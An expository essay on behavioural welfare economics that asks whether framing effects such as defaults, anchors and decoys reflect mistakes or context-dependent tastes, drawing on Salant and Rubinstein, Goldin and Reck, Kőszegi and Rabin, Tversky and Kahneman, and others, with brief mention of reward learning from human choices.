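# Telling framing effects from context-dependent tastes when the choices look the same

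## How anchors, defaults and decoys change choices

A framing effect occurs when a person chooses differently because the same options are presented differently. An employee who has to sign a form to join a pension plan may never get round to joining. If the firm instead enrolls everyone and requires a signature to leave, the same employee may never get round to leaving. Perhaps the employee has a single settled view about saving for old age, and the paperwork led to the wrong result in one of the two cases. Or the employee may want different things in the two situations, in which case the switch reflects a context-dependent taste.

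Psychologists have studied effects of this kind since at least the 1970s. The dispute over how to interpret them is mainly within behavioural welfare economics, which asks how to judge whether people are better off when their choices do not fit any single set of preferences. The dispute matters in practice because economists treat choices as evidence of value when they evaluate a policy, as do AI researchers when they train a system on what people pick.

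### From choices to preferences

An option is something a person can choose, described by the features that an evaluator thinks matter for that person's welfare. The description of a flat to rent includes the rent and the distance from work, but presumably not the typeface of the advertisement. A menu is the set of options available in one decision, whether or not anyone has written it down. For a shopper with $9, the menu consists of every basket of goods that costs $9 or less.

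A person's preferences are comparisons between options, and together they form a ranking. Textbook economics assumes that this ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It also assumes that the ranking is transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. An economist can represent such a ranking of a finite number of options by giving each option a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for options ranked higher. The drinks could be numbered 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 5 and 0, because only the order matters. Utility in this sense does not measure pleasure. Some behavioural economists also use the word for well-being, so they have to distinguish "decision utility", which accounts for what people choose, from "true utility", which is how well things go for them.

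Economists cannot directly observe how a person ranks options, so they infer the ranking from what the person chooses. This inferred ranking is called revealed preference. Paul Samuelson developed the method in the late 1930s, and Bernheim (2008) writes in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that Samuelson wanted a theory of the consumer that made no use of utility.

To see how the method works, suppose bread costs $2 a loaf and cheese $3 a piece, and a shopper with $9 buys three loaves and one piece of cheese. The shopper could have afforded one loaf and two pieces of cheese, which cost $8, so the economist records the bread-heavy basket as the preferred one. A month later bread costs $3 and cheese $2, and the shopper, who has only $7, buys the cheese-heavy basket. This is not evidence against the earlier ranking, because the bread-heavy basket now costs $11, more than the shopper has.

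Suppose the prices change again, to $1 for bread and $4 for cheese, and the shopper has $9. The cheese-heavy basket now costs exactly $9 and the bread-heavy one $7. If the shopper buys the cheese-heavy basket this time, the method implies that each basket is strictly preferred to the other, which is impossible in any ranking. Economists therefore apply the method only to choices that satisfy a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if a person chooses x when y is available, then there is no menu containing both from which the person chooses y and not x (wording slightly adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences*).

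Bernheim notes that a person who works mechanically through a checklist can satisfy the axiom with no ranking in mind, so satisfying it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The main concern here is violations, and defaults, anchors and decoys produce these conflicting choices in slightly different ways.

### Defaults and anchors

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Suppose a firm offers its staff a pension plan that takes 5 percent of pay. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In January, new starters have to tick a box to join the plan, and 30 out of 100 do. In June, the firm changes the form so that new starters are enrolled unless they tick a box to decline, and 20 out of 100 tick it, which leaves 80 enrolled. The January form is "opt-in" and the June form is "opt-out". *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019)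 defines the default effect as the difference in choices between the two, which in this firm is 50 people in every 100.

The January and June forms offered new starters the same choice between the plan and the full pay packet, and either option took at most one pen stroke. The two groups contain different people, so nobody has seen the same person choose differently on the two forms. But if the groups are alike, at least half of the staff would take the plan under the June form and refuse it under the January form.

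Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, give a simple rule that produces this behaviour. The person assigns a value to every option, and the default gets something extra. The person keeps the default if its value plus the extra is at least as high as the value of every alternative, and otherwise takes the most valuable option. Suppose a person values the plan at 5 and full pay at 6, and the extra is 2. In January full pay is the default and wins by 8 to 5. In June the plan is the default and wins by 7 to 6. A colleague who values the plan at only 3 leaves it in June, because 3 plus 2 is less than 6. So the default changes the choice only for people whose two values differ by no more than the extra.

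An anchor is a number in someone's mind that pulls the price they name or the estimate they make towards it, even though it carries no information about what is being judged. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, describe a standard way to introduce one. Researchers ask people whether they would buy a product at a price taken from an arbitrary source, such as the last digits of an official identity number, and then ask for the most they would pay.

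Suppose a wine merchant has a customer draw a numbered ticket from a bowl and asks whether she would pay that many dollars for a certain bottle. She draws 80, says no, and then says she would pay at most $30. Had she drawn 12, her limit would have been $15. If the merchant charges $20, she must choose between the bottle and the $20. She takes the bottle after drawing 80 and keeps the money after drawing 12. As with the pension form, the same menu leads to opposite choices.

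Ariely and colleagues suggest that the number on a ticket drawn from a bowl can affect what buyers will pay, even when they can see where it came from, because buyers often have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single figure. A buyer whose range is $10 to $35 will accept a price of $5 and refuse $50, but within the range an irrelevant number can tip the decision. They add that once a buyer has committed to a figure, later answers tend to fit around it, so someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle will also agree to pay $25 for a finer one. Such a buyer's choices can satisfy the weak axiom after drawing either 80 or 12, and the conflict appears only when someone compares the two sets of choices.

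### Frames and choice reversals

The wording of the pension form and the number on the ticket are both frames. Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. They write a decision as a pair (A, f), where A is the menu and f is the frame, so the January and June decisions have the same A but a different f. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use "ancillary condition" for much the same thing, a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that the evaluator considers irrelevant.

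The two definitions differ slightly. Salant and Rubinstein appeal to what a rational person would ignore, while Bernheim and Rangel appeal to what an evaluator has decided to leave out. Under either definition, somebody has to make a judgement before calling a feature a frame. Salant and Rubinstein warn against applying the label too freely. A matchmaker who chooses different men for two women from the same list is not showing a framing effect, because who the woman is affects how good the match is.

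A choice reversal occurs when a person picks x over y in one situation and y over x in another. Many writers call this a "preference reversal", but Bernheim and Rangel avoid the phrase for the sake of precision. Their caution seems right, since we observe only the choice reversing.

Whether a reversal on a single menu violates the weak axiom depends on how the observer records the choices. If the observer records the January and June decisions separately, they contradict each other and the axiom fails. But an observer who doesn't know which form was in use can record only what the person took from the menu, which was sometimes the plan and sometimes the pay. Under the revealed-preference method, this pattern means the person is indifferent between the two, so no axiom fails and the data no longer show the effect of the form.

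Adding a small bonus to one option tests that interpretation. If a new employee was indifferent between the plan and the pay, an extra $10 in pay should make them choose the pay every time, whatever the form looks like. If they still follow the default, they were not indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this test as a way to distinguish indifference from incomparability, where a person has no ranking of the two options at all. It adds that the test is open to dispute because the observer must assume how the person values the bonus.

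### Decoys

A decoy works by changing the menu. Suppose a tenant is looking at these flats, again invented:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Walk to work |
|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 10 minutes |
| B | $700 | 30 minutes |
| D | $950 | 12 minutes |

Flats A and B trade off rent against distance from work, and the tenant, shown only those two, takes B. Then the agent adds flat D. D costs more than A and is further from work, so nobody who cares only about rent and distance has a reason to prefer it to A. D is much closer to work than B, however, so it is not worse than B on both counts. The tenant ignores D and now takes A instead of B.

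*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) introduced this arrangement to marketing research. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The decoy is "asymmetrically dominated" because only one of the original options dominates it. The paper calls A, the option the decoy should help, the target and B the competitor.

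These choices violate the weak axiom. The tenant chose A from {A, B, D}, so under the axiom they should never choose B over A from a menu containing both, but they chose B from {A, B}. No ranking of the three flats can produce both choices, because the first requires A to rank above B and the second requires the reverse.

Researchers usually study the share of a group that chooses each option, not one tenant's choices, so Huber and colleagues use a condition called regularity. Under regularity, adding an option to a menu never raises the probability that people choose an option already there. This holds if everyone has a fixed ranking. Anyone who takes A from the three flats ranks A above B, and would therefore have taken A from the pair. Adding flat D might reduce the number of tenants who take A, but it cannot increase it. If 40 tenants in a hundred take A from the pair and 55 take it once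 D is on the list, at least 15 of them have switched from B to A.

Huber and colleagues list several reasons why a decoy might have this effect. D widens the range of rents, which now run up to $950, and this may make the $200 gap between A and B look smaller. Or the tenant may be saving effort by settling for the easy comparison of A with D over the hard comparison of A with B, and so ends up with A. Both explanations make the tenant's choice seem somewhat foolish.

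The same paper repeats an example from the psychologists Corbin and Marley. A diner has a rule never to order the most expensive dish. Offered steak and a cheaper fish, the diner orders fish. If the restaurant adds lobster at a higher price than the steak, steak is no longer the most expensive dish, and the diner may order it. These choices have the same form as the tenant's, with B (fish) chosen from the pair and A (steak) from the three. But the diner has an understandable reason for the rule, perhaps not wanting to seem greedy, and what counts as greedy depends on what else is on the menu.

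### What people use choices for

Welfare economics judges whether a change leaves a person better off, usually by looking at choices. Bernheim separates two reasons for relying on them. One is the view that well-being consists in achieving one's objectives, and choices show what those objectives are. The other is the view that choices give guidance simply because they are the person's own, so no theory about what lies behind them is needed. Either way, the procedure is simple as long as people are consistent. To learn which of two pension plans would suit a firm's staff better, an economist can look at which one they take.

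The economist cannot use this procedure to decide whether the 50 in every hundred staff whose choice follows the form should be in the plan, because their January choices count against it and their June choices count in favour of it. The firm still has to print one form or the other.

In reward learning, engineers have a program use people's choices or ratings to estimate a numerical objective for an AI system to pursue, much as an economist reconstructs a utility function. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations and physical corrections of a robot as choices from a set of possible behaviours. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns each correction into a preference for the corrected behaviour over the behaviour it replaced.

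The economist and the engineer therefore both need to know whether a reversal by the new starter, the wine buyer or the tenant means that one of the two choices is an error, or that the person wants different things in different contexts.

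## Why the same choices fit both a mistake and a taste

Giving the default an extra 2 explains why the new starter takes the pay in January and the pension plan in June, but it doesn't show whether that extra is worth anything to the starter.

### One formula, two accounts of welfare

Let u(x) be the value a person places on option x when the frame has no influence, and let V(x, frame) be whatever an economist has to add to u(x) to predict what the person picks. The person then takes the option with the highest total:

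u(x) + V(x, frame)

V is the behavioural component. For the new starter, u is 5 for the plan and 6 for full pay, and V adds 2 to the default.

If V is a bias, the starter's welfare is u alone, and the June form left them with a plan worth 5 when they could have had something worth 6. If V is a taste, their welfare is u + V, so the plan was worth 7 to them in June and nothing went wrong. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, call this the problem of "biases versus strange preferences".

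More choices of the same kind will not show which reading is correct. Both readings predict behaviour from the same total and differ only in how much of it they count as welfare. If the starter does something unexpected on a third form, the economist will have to revise u or V, but the revision will be the same on both readings. Any choice that fits one reading therefore fits the other. The truth may also lie between the two readings, and Naik and Reck allow for this by giving V a weight between 0 and 1.

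They also point out that putting the question this way assumes the person chooses well once V's influence is removed. Someone who saves too little no matter what the form looks like is making a mistake that neither reading covers.

### The cost of leaving a default

A bonus for choosing the default has the same effect on choices as an equal penalty for leaving it. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, model a person who acts as if leaving the default carries a fixed penalty, γ (gamma), so V is 0 for the default and −γ for every other option. They call γ an "as-if cost" because people choose as if leaving would make them worse off by γ, whether or not it really would.

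Suppose a firm puts an employee in savings plan D by default, and plan E would be worth $30 more to her. Her γ is $50. Moving to E would score 30 − 50 = −20 compared with staying, so she stays in D.

The firm could work out both numbers from her choices. If it adds a cash bonus to E, she switches once the bonus passes $20, because the bonus plus her $30 preference for E then exceeds the $50. If it makes E the default and attaches the bonus to D, she needs more than $80 to switch, since the bonus must cover both the $50 and the $30 she gives up. γ is half the sum of 20 and 80, and the amount by which she prefers E is half the difference. But she would need the same $20 and $80 whether the $50 stood for an evening of paperwork she would hate or for nothing at all.

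Suppose the firm could either remove the default and make her choose, or make E the default. In this model, having to choose costs her the same γ as opting out of a default.

| What the firm does | Her gain if γ is a bias | Her gain if γ is a real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her choose | $30 | −$20 |
| Makes E the default | $30 | $30 |

When the firm makes her choose, she picks E. If γ is a bias, she is $30 better off. If γ is real, she has also sat through an evening that she would have paid $50 to avoid. Making E the default gets her the better plan with no paperwork, so she gains $30 either way. The firm can therefore prefer E to D as a default without knowing whether γ is a bias or real, but it needs to know before it makes her choose.

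Goldin and Reck write π for the share of γ that really lowers welfare. The employee's gain from a forced choice is 30 − 50π, which is positive if π is below 0.6. Different explanations of default effects imply different values of π. If the paperwork is as bad as she thinks, π is 1. If γ looks large only because it never occurred to her to look at the plans, π is 0. Present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what happens now, implies a value in between. Suppose the paperwork really costs her $25 but she counts later benefits at half their value. She won't act for a benefit of less than $50, so γ is 50 and π is one half. Making her choose would then leave her $5 better off.

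Choosing a policy for a whole workforce is harder, because people want different plans. Goldin and Reck show that if everyone prefers the same option, the firm should make it the default whatever π is. When people disagree, any default will leave some of them either to go to the trouble of leaving it or to put up with a plan they like less. A forced choice is then the best available policy if π is low enough for everyone, and the worst if π is high enough.

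They applied this to one firm's 401(k) plan, a common type of American workplace pension. Assuming that employees who pick their own contribution rate pick well, the firm should make everyone choose if less than 8 percent of the as-if cost is real, which is about $160 for the median employee. Above that threshold, it should use the default that the fewest people opt out of, which at this firm was the rate that brought in the largest employer contribution. Avoiding the trouble of sorting out a pension could plausibly be worth more than $160 to one person and less to another, and we can't tell from the firm's records of who chose what how much of the cost is real.

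Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov had earlier found that the best default was much the same under several explanations of the default effect. Goldin and Reck agree that the ambiguity often does little harm if the only question is which default to set. It starts to matter when a forced choice is also possible.

Whether a choice reflects a mistake or a taste can matter even when the question is whether to remove an obviously bad option. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, consider people who stay in a health insurance plan after another plan has become cheaper for the same cover. If switching is a real burden, they stayed because they didn't expect the saving to be worth the trouble, so withdrawing their old plan can only hurt them. If the burden is mostly imaginary, withdrawing the plan saves them money with little or no trouble.

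### Losses and long odds

Naik and Reck fit two other well-known patterns into the same formula. One is reference dependence, in which people compare an outcome with a reference point and give extra weight to falling short. V is then minus the size of the shortfall, multiplied by a number that measures how much the person minds losses.

Suppose a woman paid $300,000 for a house that is now worth $280,000 to her, and a buyer offers $290,000. If she gives each dollar of loss an extra weight of 2, the $10,000 loss takes $20,000 off the offer, so she treats it as worth $270,000 and refuses. Refusing costs her $10,000 if the extra weight is a bias, but it is the right choice if the weight is a taste, because selling at a loss would have been unpleasant enough to outweigh the $10,000 gain.

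In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) study German workers' retirement decisions, with the official retirement age as a reference point. They find that small increases in that age raise welfare, while paying people to retire later has ambiguous welfare effects.

The other pattern is probability weighting, in which people act as if a small chance were larger than it is. Here V is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's value times the gap between the weight the person gives it and its true probability. Take a $1 lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning $1 million. It pays back 10 cents on average. A buyer who treats the chance as one in 500,000 values the ticket at $2, so u is $0.10 and V is $1.90. If the weighting is a bias, the buyer loses 90 cents on average, but if it is a taste, the ticket is worth a dollar more to the buyer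 than its price. Naik and Reck cite a study of American state lotteries by Lockwood and colleagues, who had to leave open which reading was right.

### Writing the frame into the option

In all these cases V is not part of the option. Someone who favours the taste reading can go further and include the frame in the option. In January the starter chose between "pay, as the default" and "the plan, by ticking a box". In June the choice was between "the plan, as the default" and "pay, by ticking a box". These are four different options, so the starter never reversed a choice between the same two.

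Philosophers have argued about this move for decades, often using John Broome's character Maurice. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells the story. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, yet he seems to have good reasons for them.

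The usual way to remove the circle in Maurice's preferences is to count staying at home as two different outcomes. He then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home as a coward last.

Filipović then introduces Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He sounds confused, but the same repair makes his preferences transitive. He likes "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" best and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" least. This repair works for any cycle of preferences, so transitivity rules nothing out if people may redescribe options freely. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, calls this the "emptiness problem".

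If every feature of a situation goes into the description of the options, choices become harder to learn from because, as Bernheim and Rangel observe, each option then occurs in exactly one situation. The starter has compared "the plan, as the default" only with "pay, by ticking a box". To decide between the forms, the firm would need to know how the starter compares "the plan, as the default" with "pay, as the default", but neither form offers that choice.

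Bernheim and Rangel also consider a person who picks y over x the day before but x over y on the day. We could remove the conflict by describing the options as "x, chosen by the person on the day", "x, chosen by the person the day before", and so on. But a planner deciding on this person's behalf can only offer "x, chosen by the planner", which the person has never accepted or refused, so neither of the earlier choices is any guide. The redescription has to stop somewhere if choices are to be useful, and there is no agreed rule for where.

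### Choosing between situations

Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice between situations is itself another situation, with its own menu and frame. On this view, asking the starter which form to use would raise the same problem again. Kőszegi and Rabin formalized this difficulty as a theorem.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, write h(x|X) for how well off a person is when she picks x from the menu X. They assume that she is perfectly rational, so she always picks whatever makes her best off given the menu. They prove that for any record of her choices and any menu Z in that record, some version of h fits every choice and also makes Z the menu with which she is best off.

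They describe the result as trivial, and it is easy to see why it holds. We can take any h that fits her choices and add a million to h(x|Z) for every option x in Z. Every option in Z goes up by the same amount, so her choice from Z stays the same, as do her choices from all other menus. But Z is now better for her than any other menu. We could have done the same for any menu.

The paper's first example is deliberately absurd. Suppose a woman's welfare is 10 if an early and painful death is her only option, 5 if she eats cake when she could have chosen death, and 0 if she chooses death when she could have had cake. She will always choose cake when she can. She would like to have no say in the matter, but no choice we give her can show this. Even a choice between the menus {death} and {cake, death} gives her a way to avoid death, and taking it scores 5 while refusing it scores 0.

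Kőszegi and Rabin are content to leave that case to common sense, but they think others are more serious. When experimenters ask people to divide money with a stranger who has done them no harm, most would rather have $11 for themselves and $25 for the stranger than $10 each. They may still mind a great deal that they have less than the stranger, and be happier if someone else imposed $10 each. They may choose the unequal split because they would feel even worse about taking $15 away from the stranger themselves.

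The firm with savings plans D and E has the same problem. It wants to know whether its employee is better off with a default or a forced choice, but it can't tell from what she picks in each situation. The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved a related result about machines that learn from human behaviour.

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin still think that choices reveal a lot once we add an assumption or two, and that economists have always added them, usually without saying so. Their example is a woman who bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, but takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails, she favors bets that pay more on heads, and when she sees no flips, she takes the bets with the higher payouts. If we assume that she values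 money the same however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is "due" after a run of heads, which is the gambler's fallacy.

Once we know this, we can use it to find out what else she likes. Suppose that after three heads she is offered bets that pay in fruit. She turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. Since she expects tails, she evidently thinks she is choosing four oranges over five apples, so she must prefer oranges. Her choice shows this preference even though it is a bad way to satisfy it.

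An opponent could still say that she makes no mistake and simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that this explanation fits every choice. With a further assumption about when betting is good for her, it can also lead to the same conclusions about her welfare. They prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because it lets us predict what she will do in new cases, whereas the opponent has to invent a new taste after each one. That seems a good reason, but it depends on a view about what makes a good theory rather than on evidence from her choices.

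### What other evidence could show

The formula and the theorem both support the claim that choices alone cannot separate a bias from a taste. Saying that no evidence of any kind could separate them is a much stronger claim.

The firm could, for instance, make half its staff choose a plan, leave the other half with the default, and later ask everyone how they are doing. If the answers were a good measure of well-being, they would show whether a forced choice helps or harms people like our employee. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend such comparisons, partly because nobody has to decide first whether staying with the default was a mistake. For cases where choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky combine people's choices with their reports of well-being in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024). In experiments on sharing, they find that methods based on choices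 alone mismeasure welfare, even when they include choices between menus.

Evidence about how people decide can also help. Goldin and Reck discuss two studies, mostly of health insurance, in which people behaved as if it cost them thousands of dollars to switch. The figure fell to hundreds once the researchers allowed for inattention, which makes it harder to believe that the whole original sum was a real burden. But Goldin and Reck add that someone still has to judge whether paying attention would itself have made these people worse off, and they find it hard to imagine a convincing test of how much of γ is real.

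Kőszegi and Rabin think no data could ever establish whether a choice was, strictly speaking, a mistake. If a woman picks x from {x, y}, we might measure how she feels with x, and how she feels when y is all she can have. But to call her choice a mistake, we would need to know how she would have felt had she picked y with x still available, and we can never measure that because she didn't pick y. They don't think this matters much for policy, because policymakers have to compare situations and can do so without knowing whether the choice was a mistake.

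Both readings also assume that there is a right answer. Naik and Reck suppose that the person's choices in some frame show what is best for that person, though we may never be able to tell which frame it is. Bernheim, in later work, doubts that a right answer exists. He finds it more plausible that people weigh the many sides of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights depend on the context. "True preferences" would then be a fiction, if sometimes a useful one. The wine buyer whose limit depended on her ticket would have no real limit, so it would make no sense to ask which ticket had distorted it.

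## The case that framing effects are mistakes

Bernheim has doubts about true preferences, but many behavioural economists assume that people like the new starter have a latent preference, a stable ranking that lies behind their choices. They think frames distort how people act on that preference, which makes V a bias. This view is hard to defend by starting with pensions, because reasonable people disagree about how much to save. It is easier to defend for choices where the person would agree that only the wording has changed.

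### Equivalent descriptions

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) state the principle that different descriptions of the same choice problem should lead to the same preference. They call this invariance, and others call it description invariance. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the chooser, on reflection, would say they are. The chooser, rather than an economist with a theory of welfare, therefore judges what is irrelevant.

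In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, officials expect a disease to kill 600 people. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people, 72 percent chose A. Another 155 people were offered the same two programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under C, the reworded A, 400 people will die. Under D, the reworded B, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. In this group, 78 percent chose D. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in them would have chosen A under the first wording and D under the second.

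It is hard to believe that Tversky and Kahneman's respondents care more about the same 200 survivors when nobody mentions the 400 dead. Tversky and Kahneman sometimes showed both versions to the same people and discussed the conflict with them. Many still wanted the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as deaths, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. When Tversky and Kahneman's colleagues described two treatments for lung cancer by how many patients survive, 18 percent of respondents preferred radiation to surgery. When they gave the same figures as deaths, 44 percent did, and the shift was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

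Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to visual illusions, which persist after we know about them. Arrowheads drawn on the ends of a line can change how long it looks without changing its length. The comparison favours treating framing effects as mistakes, but we can check a line's length with a ruler. To apply the comparison to choices, we need some way to show which of two conflicting choices is wrong.

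Invariance alone cannot show which of two inconsistent valuations is mistaken. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to double its value, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

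### Savage's tickets

One way to find out which choice is wrong is to let the person look again. The statistician Leonard Savage did this with his own choices in a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The puzzle has two parts:

- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with a 10 percent chance, $500,000 with an 89 percent chance, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with an 11 percent chance and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with a 10 percent chance and otherwise nothing.

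Savage first chose 1 over 2 and 4 over 3, as many people do. This conflicts with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The theory allows someone to choose 1 and 3, or 2 and 4, but not 1 and 4. Savage had written down axioms for this very theory, so he rearranged the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

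| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he reasoned that only the first 11 tickets matter. On those tickets, gamble 3 is identical to gamble 1, and gamble 4 is identical to gamble 2. Both choices therefore depend on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

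The episode fits the mistake view well, because Savage changed his mind by his own standards. But Infante and colleagues point out that he compared his two conflicting inclinations with a third, about the eleven tickets, and trusted the third more. He could have removed the conflict just as well by keeping gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2. His argument also depends on ignoring tickets that pay the same either way. Tversky and Kahneman call this principle cancellation and note that many theorists reject it.

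### The marble lotteries

Tversky and Kahneman's marble lotteries need only a weaker principle, dominance, which rules out choosing a dominated option such as the decoy flat. In the first problem, a person draws one marble from a box of 100 and wins or loses money according to its colour:

| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 90 marbles: $0 | 6: win $45 | 1: win $30 | 1: lose $15 | 2: lose $15 |
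| Lottery B | 90 marbles: $0 | 6: win $45 | 1: win $45 | 1: lose $10 | 2: lose $15 |

B is better than A on green and blue and equal to it on the other colours. All 88 respondents chose B.

The second problem uses the same lotteries but merges marbles that pay the same amount. C is A with the blue and yellow marbles combined, and D is B with the red and green ones combined:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
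|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery C | 90 marbles: $0 | 6: win $45 | 1: win $30 | 3: lose $15 |
| Lottery D | 90 marbles: $0 | 7: win $45 | 1: lose $10 | 2: lose $15 |

Of 124 respondents, 58 percent chose lottery C over lottery D, although they knew that a tenth of them would play their chosen lottery for real. C is worth 20 cents less than D on average, and no prize or probability in C makes up for the difference. C looks better because it has two winning colours and one losing colour, while D has one winning colour and two losing ones.

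People can also choose a dominated option because they consider decisions one at a time. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73 percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is better whether they win or lose. When people see the two combinations already added up, they always choose the better one.

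These are the clearest mistakes in the literature on framing. An opponent could still argue that the people who chose C had a taste for it, but it would have to be a taste for how the marbles were coloured, because C and A offer the same chance of each prize.

One worry is that "transparent" might just mean "presented so that people choose as the theory says they should". Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, note that neither Savage nor Tversky and Kahneman defined the term, and they offer a definition. A transparent layout separates the outcomes that two lotteries share, lists the remaining ones from best to worst, and gives both lotteries the same probability in each column. The probabilities in each row must add up to one, and no column may have a probability of zero. Every pair of lotteries has exactly one such layout,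 so a researcher can't pick the version that gives the desired answer. Leland and colleagues acknowledge that their definition rests on expected utility theory. This matters for Savage's gambles, where people dispute the theory itself, but much less for the marbles, because nearly everyone accepts dominance.

### Which requirement of rationality fails

The marble lotteries obscure a relation between two options. The disease problem seems instead to prompt people to think of different reasons. Gold and List (2002), in *Framing as Path-Dependence*, model this as a person considering propositions one at a time. The person has an initial disposition towards each proposition, meaning the answer they would give if they considered it alone. If the propositions they have already accepted logically settle a new one, they accept that answer whatever their disposition. Otherwise they follow their disposition.

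In the disease problem, describing the options in terms of lives saved might bring to mind the principle that we shouldn't risk saving nobody when we could save some people for certain. A saves some people for certain and B might save nobody, so someone applying this principle concludes that A is better. Describing the options in terms of deaths might instead bring to mind the principle that we shouldn't condemn some people to certain death when there is a chance that nobody will die, so the same person concludes that D is better. Each principle sounds reasonable, but the two conclusions contradict each other because A is the same option as C, and B is the same as D.

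Gold and List prove that in this model a person's verdict on a proposition can depend on the order in which they consider propositions if and only if their initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about it. Some of the things they are disposed to accept imply the proposition and others imply its negation, even if they haven't noticed. If the person is disposed to accept either each proposition or its negation, but never both, then their dispositions violate deductive closure, the requirement that anyone who accepts some propositions also accepts whatever follows from them.

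Suppose an employee is inclined to accept three claims: she should save as much as her employer will match, her employer matches 5 percent of pay, and she should not save 5 percent. If she considers the first two together, she concludes that she should save 5 percent. If she starts with the last two, she rejects the first. She fails to accept something that follows from her other views, though she never accepts a flat contradiction.

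The result partly supports the mistake view. Within the model, the order of consideration can only sway someone whose commitments conflict, so a reversal of this kind is a sign that something is wrong. However, the theorem doesn't determine which commitment to give up. Gold and List also suppose that the person in the disease problem may have no ranking of the programmes until they have thought about the principles. Such a person is inconsistent, but has no latent preference for the wording to distort. Showing that framing effects involve errors therefore doesn't establish that a stable ranking lies behind them.

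### Nudges and the search for latent preferences

Libertarian paternalism, the policy programme that made this view famous, depends on a ranking of the options as well as the claim that framing effects are mistakes. Under this programme, a planner changes the frame so that people choose better, but forbids nothing and leaves prices more or less alone. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call such a change a nudge. Their standard example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front, so she might as well choose what is best for the customers.

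Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues explain that these judgements are the ones people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, they call trying to work out these judgements "preference purification". For the firm with the two pension forms, this would mean finding out what the half of its staff who follow the form would choose under those ideal conditions.

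Some economists assume that a person has a latent preference, specify how the frame turns it into behaviour, and then try to calculate the preference from the person's choices. The firm's cash bonuses for switching savings plans worked in much the same way, if we treat the pull of the default as a bias.

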